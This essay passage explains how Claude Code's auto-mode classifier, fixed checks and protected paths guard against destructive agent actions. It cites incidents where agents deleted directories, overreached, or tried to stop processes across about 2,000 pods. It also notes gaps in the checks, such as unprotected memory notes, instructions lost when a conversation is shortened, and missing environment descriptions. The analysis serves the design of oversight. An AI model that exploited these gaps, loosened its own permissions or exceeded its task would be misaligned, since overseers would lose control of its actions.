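A coding agent's working files have the best protection. The fixed check covers the whole working directory, which is what the sub-agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection deleted. The classifier is also meant to stop Claude from irreversibly destroying any file that existed before the session. Claude can still delete files it has just made, which is usually harmless and often useful.

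Claude Code partly guards against damage to the rest of the machine. Its fixed check includes the system's top-level directories, and it sends the classifier changes to the user's shell configuration files. A wrong setting elsewhere might still break the machine without matching any rule. The classifier would then have to recognise the danger by following its general instruction to look at an action's real effects.

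The published list has no rule about an agent ending its own process. Agents do this by accident, for instance when one restarts a stuck server by stopping every program with a certain name, and the program running the agent has that name too. In the nearest example from Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, or groups of running programs. The classifier caught it, but the danger Anthropic describes was to training jobs on hundreds of GPUs, not to Claude's own process. Ending its own process often does an agent no lasting harm, because the user can resume the saved conversation. It is more serious if the process was halfway through writing an important file.

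The rules treat changes to Claude's own settings much more strictly. Most of Claude Code's configuration is in "protected paths". In auto mode, Claude can't change these files without review, even if the user has written a rule that allows it. Other rules stop Claude from loosening its own permissions or altering the record of its session. Their main purpose is to keep Claude under supervision, which is closer to preventing what Everitt and colleagues call reward tampering than to preventing accidents. But such rules also make an agent less likely to garble its settings by mistake.

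The agent's memory notes don't have this special protection, presumably because Claude has to update them in normal work. The classifier would probably not help much anyway. A false note such as "the user keeps no important files in this folder" looks like any other note, and it does no harm until Claude acts on it in a later session, for example by deleting the folder. The classifier would review that deletion and have another chance to prevent the damage.

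The classifier is safer from damage than the agent's notes because it runs on a server, where a command that ruins the user's computer can't reach it. Everitt and colleagues had to assume that a working evaluator always exists. Claude Code doesn't need that assumption for the actions it sends to the classifier, because it refuses them when no verdict arrives.

### Where the classifier's knowledge comes from

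Some of the classifier's knowledge about danger comes from the text its language model was trained on. Unlike the fear model in Atari games, it doesn't learn from the damage its own agent causes. The training text presumably includes thousands of explanations of what the delete command does and what a home directory contains, many of them by people who had lost their files. This knowledge lets the classifier judge a command that no rule mentions.

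The written rules draw on accidents that Anthropic's employees have had with agents, which helps protect customers who have never had one. Anthropic keeps a log of its agents' misbehaviour, and it tuned the classifier to catch two kinds of mistake for which it had examples. In one, an agent does more than the user wanted. In the other, it misjudges how far an action's effects will spread, for example by treating a shared resource as its own.

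Neither source covers what is on a particular machine, so the classifier has to get this from the conversation, the project's CLAUDE.md and a description of the environment that users or their companies can write. Anthropic advises describing the infrastructure as one would to a new engineer. Claude Code can also draft the description from the project's files and the commands in recent sessions. If nobody describes the machine, the classifier assumes an ordinary developer's computer, or a server that tests code, with open access to the internet.

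Suppose Claude Code runs on a small server and keeps its credentials on an external drive labelled "old backups". A user asks Claude to erase that drive to make space. The classifier would probably allow this, because the user asked for that specific action. If the description included one sentence saying that the agent can't run without the drive, the classifier would have a reason to block the command. It wouldn't need a theory of how the agent is part of its world, because the sentence states an ordinary fact about the drive. But somebody has to know that fact and write it down. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when it lacks information about the environment.

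The classifier can also lose instructions that a user gives in conversation. If a user tells Claude not to touch the server's configuration, the classifier treats this as a reason to block such changes. But it rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

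For similar reasons, Willison trusts a sandbox more than a classifier. A sandbox limits which files and network connections an agent can reach, without having to interpret the agent's commands. It protects the user's computer better than it protects the agent. In Docker's version of the December accident, the agent runs the same command inside a sandbox and wipes its own workspace. The developer then deletes the sandbox and starts a new one.
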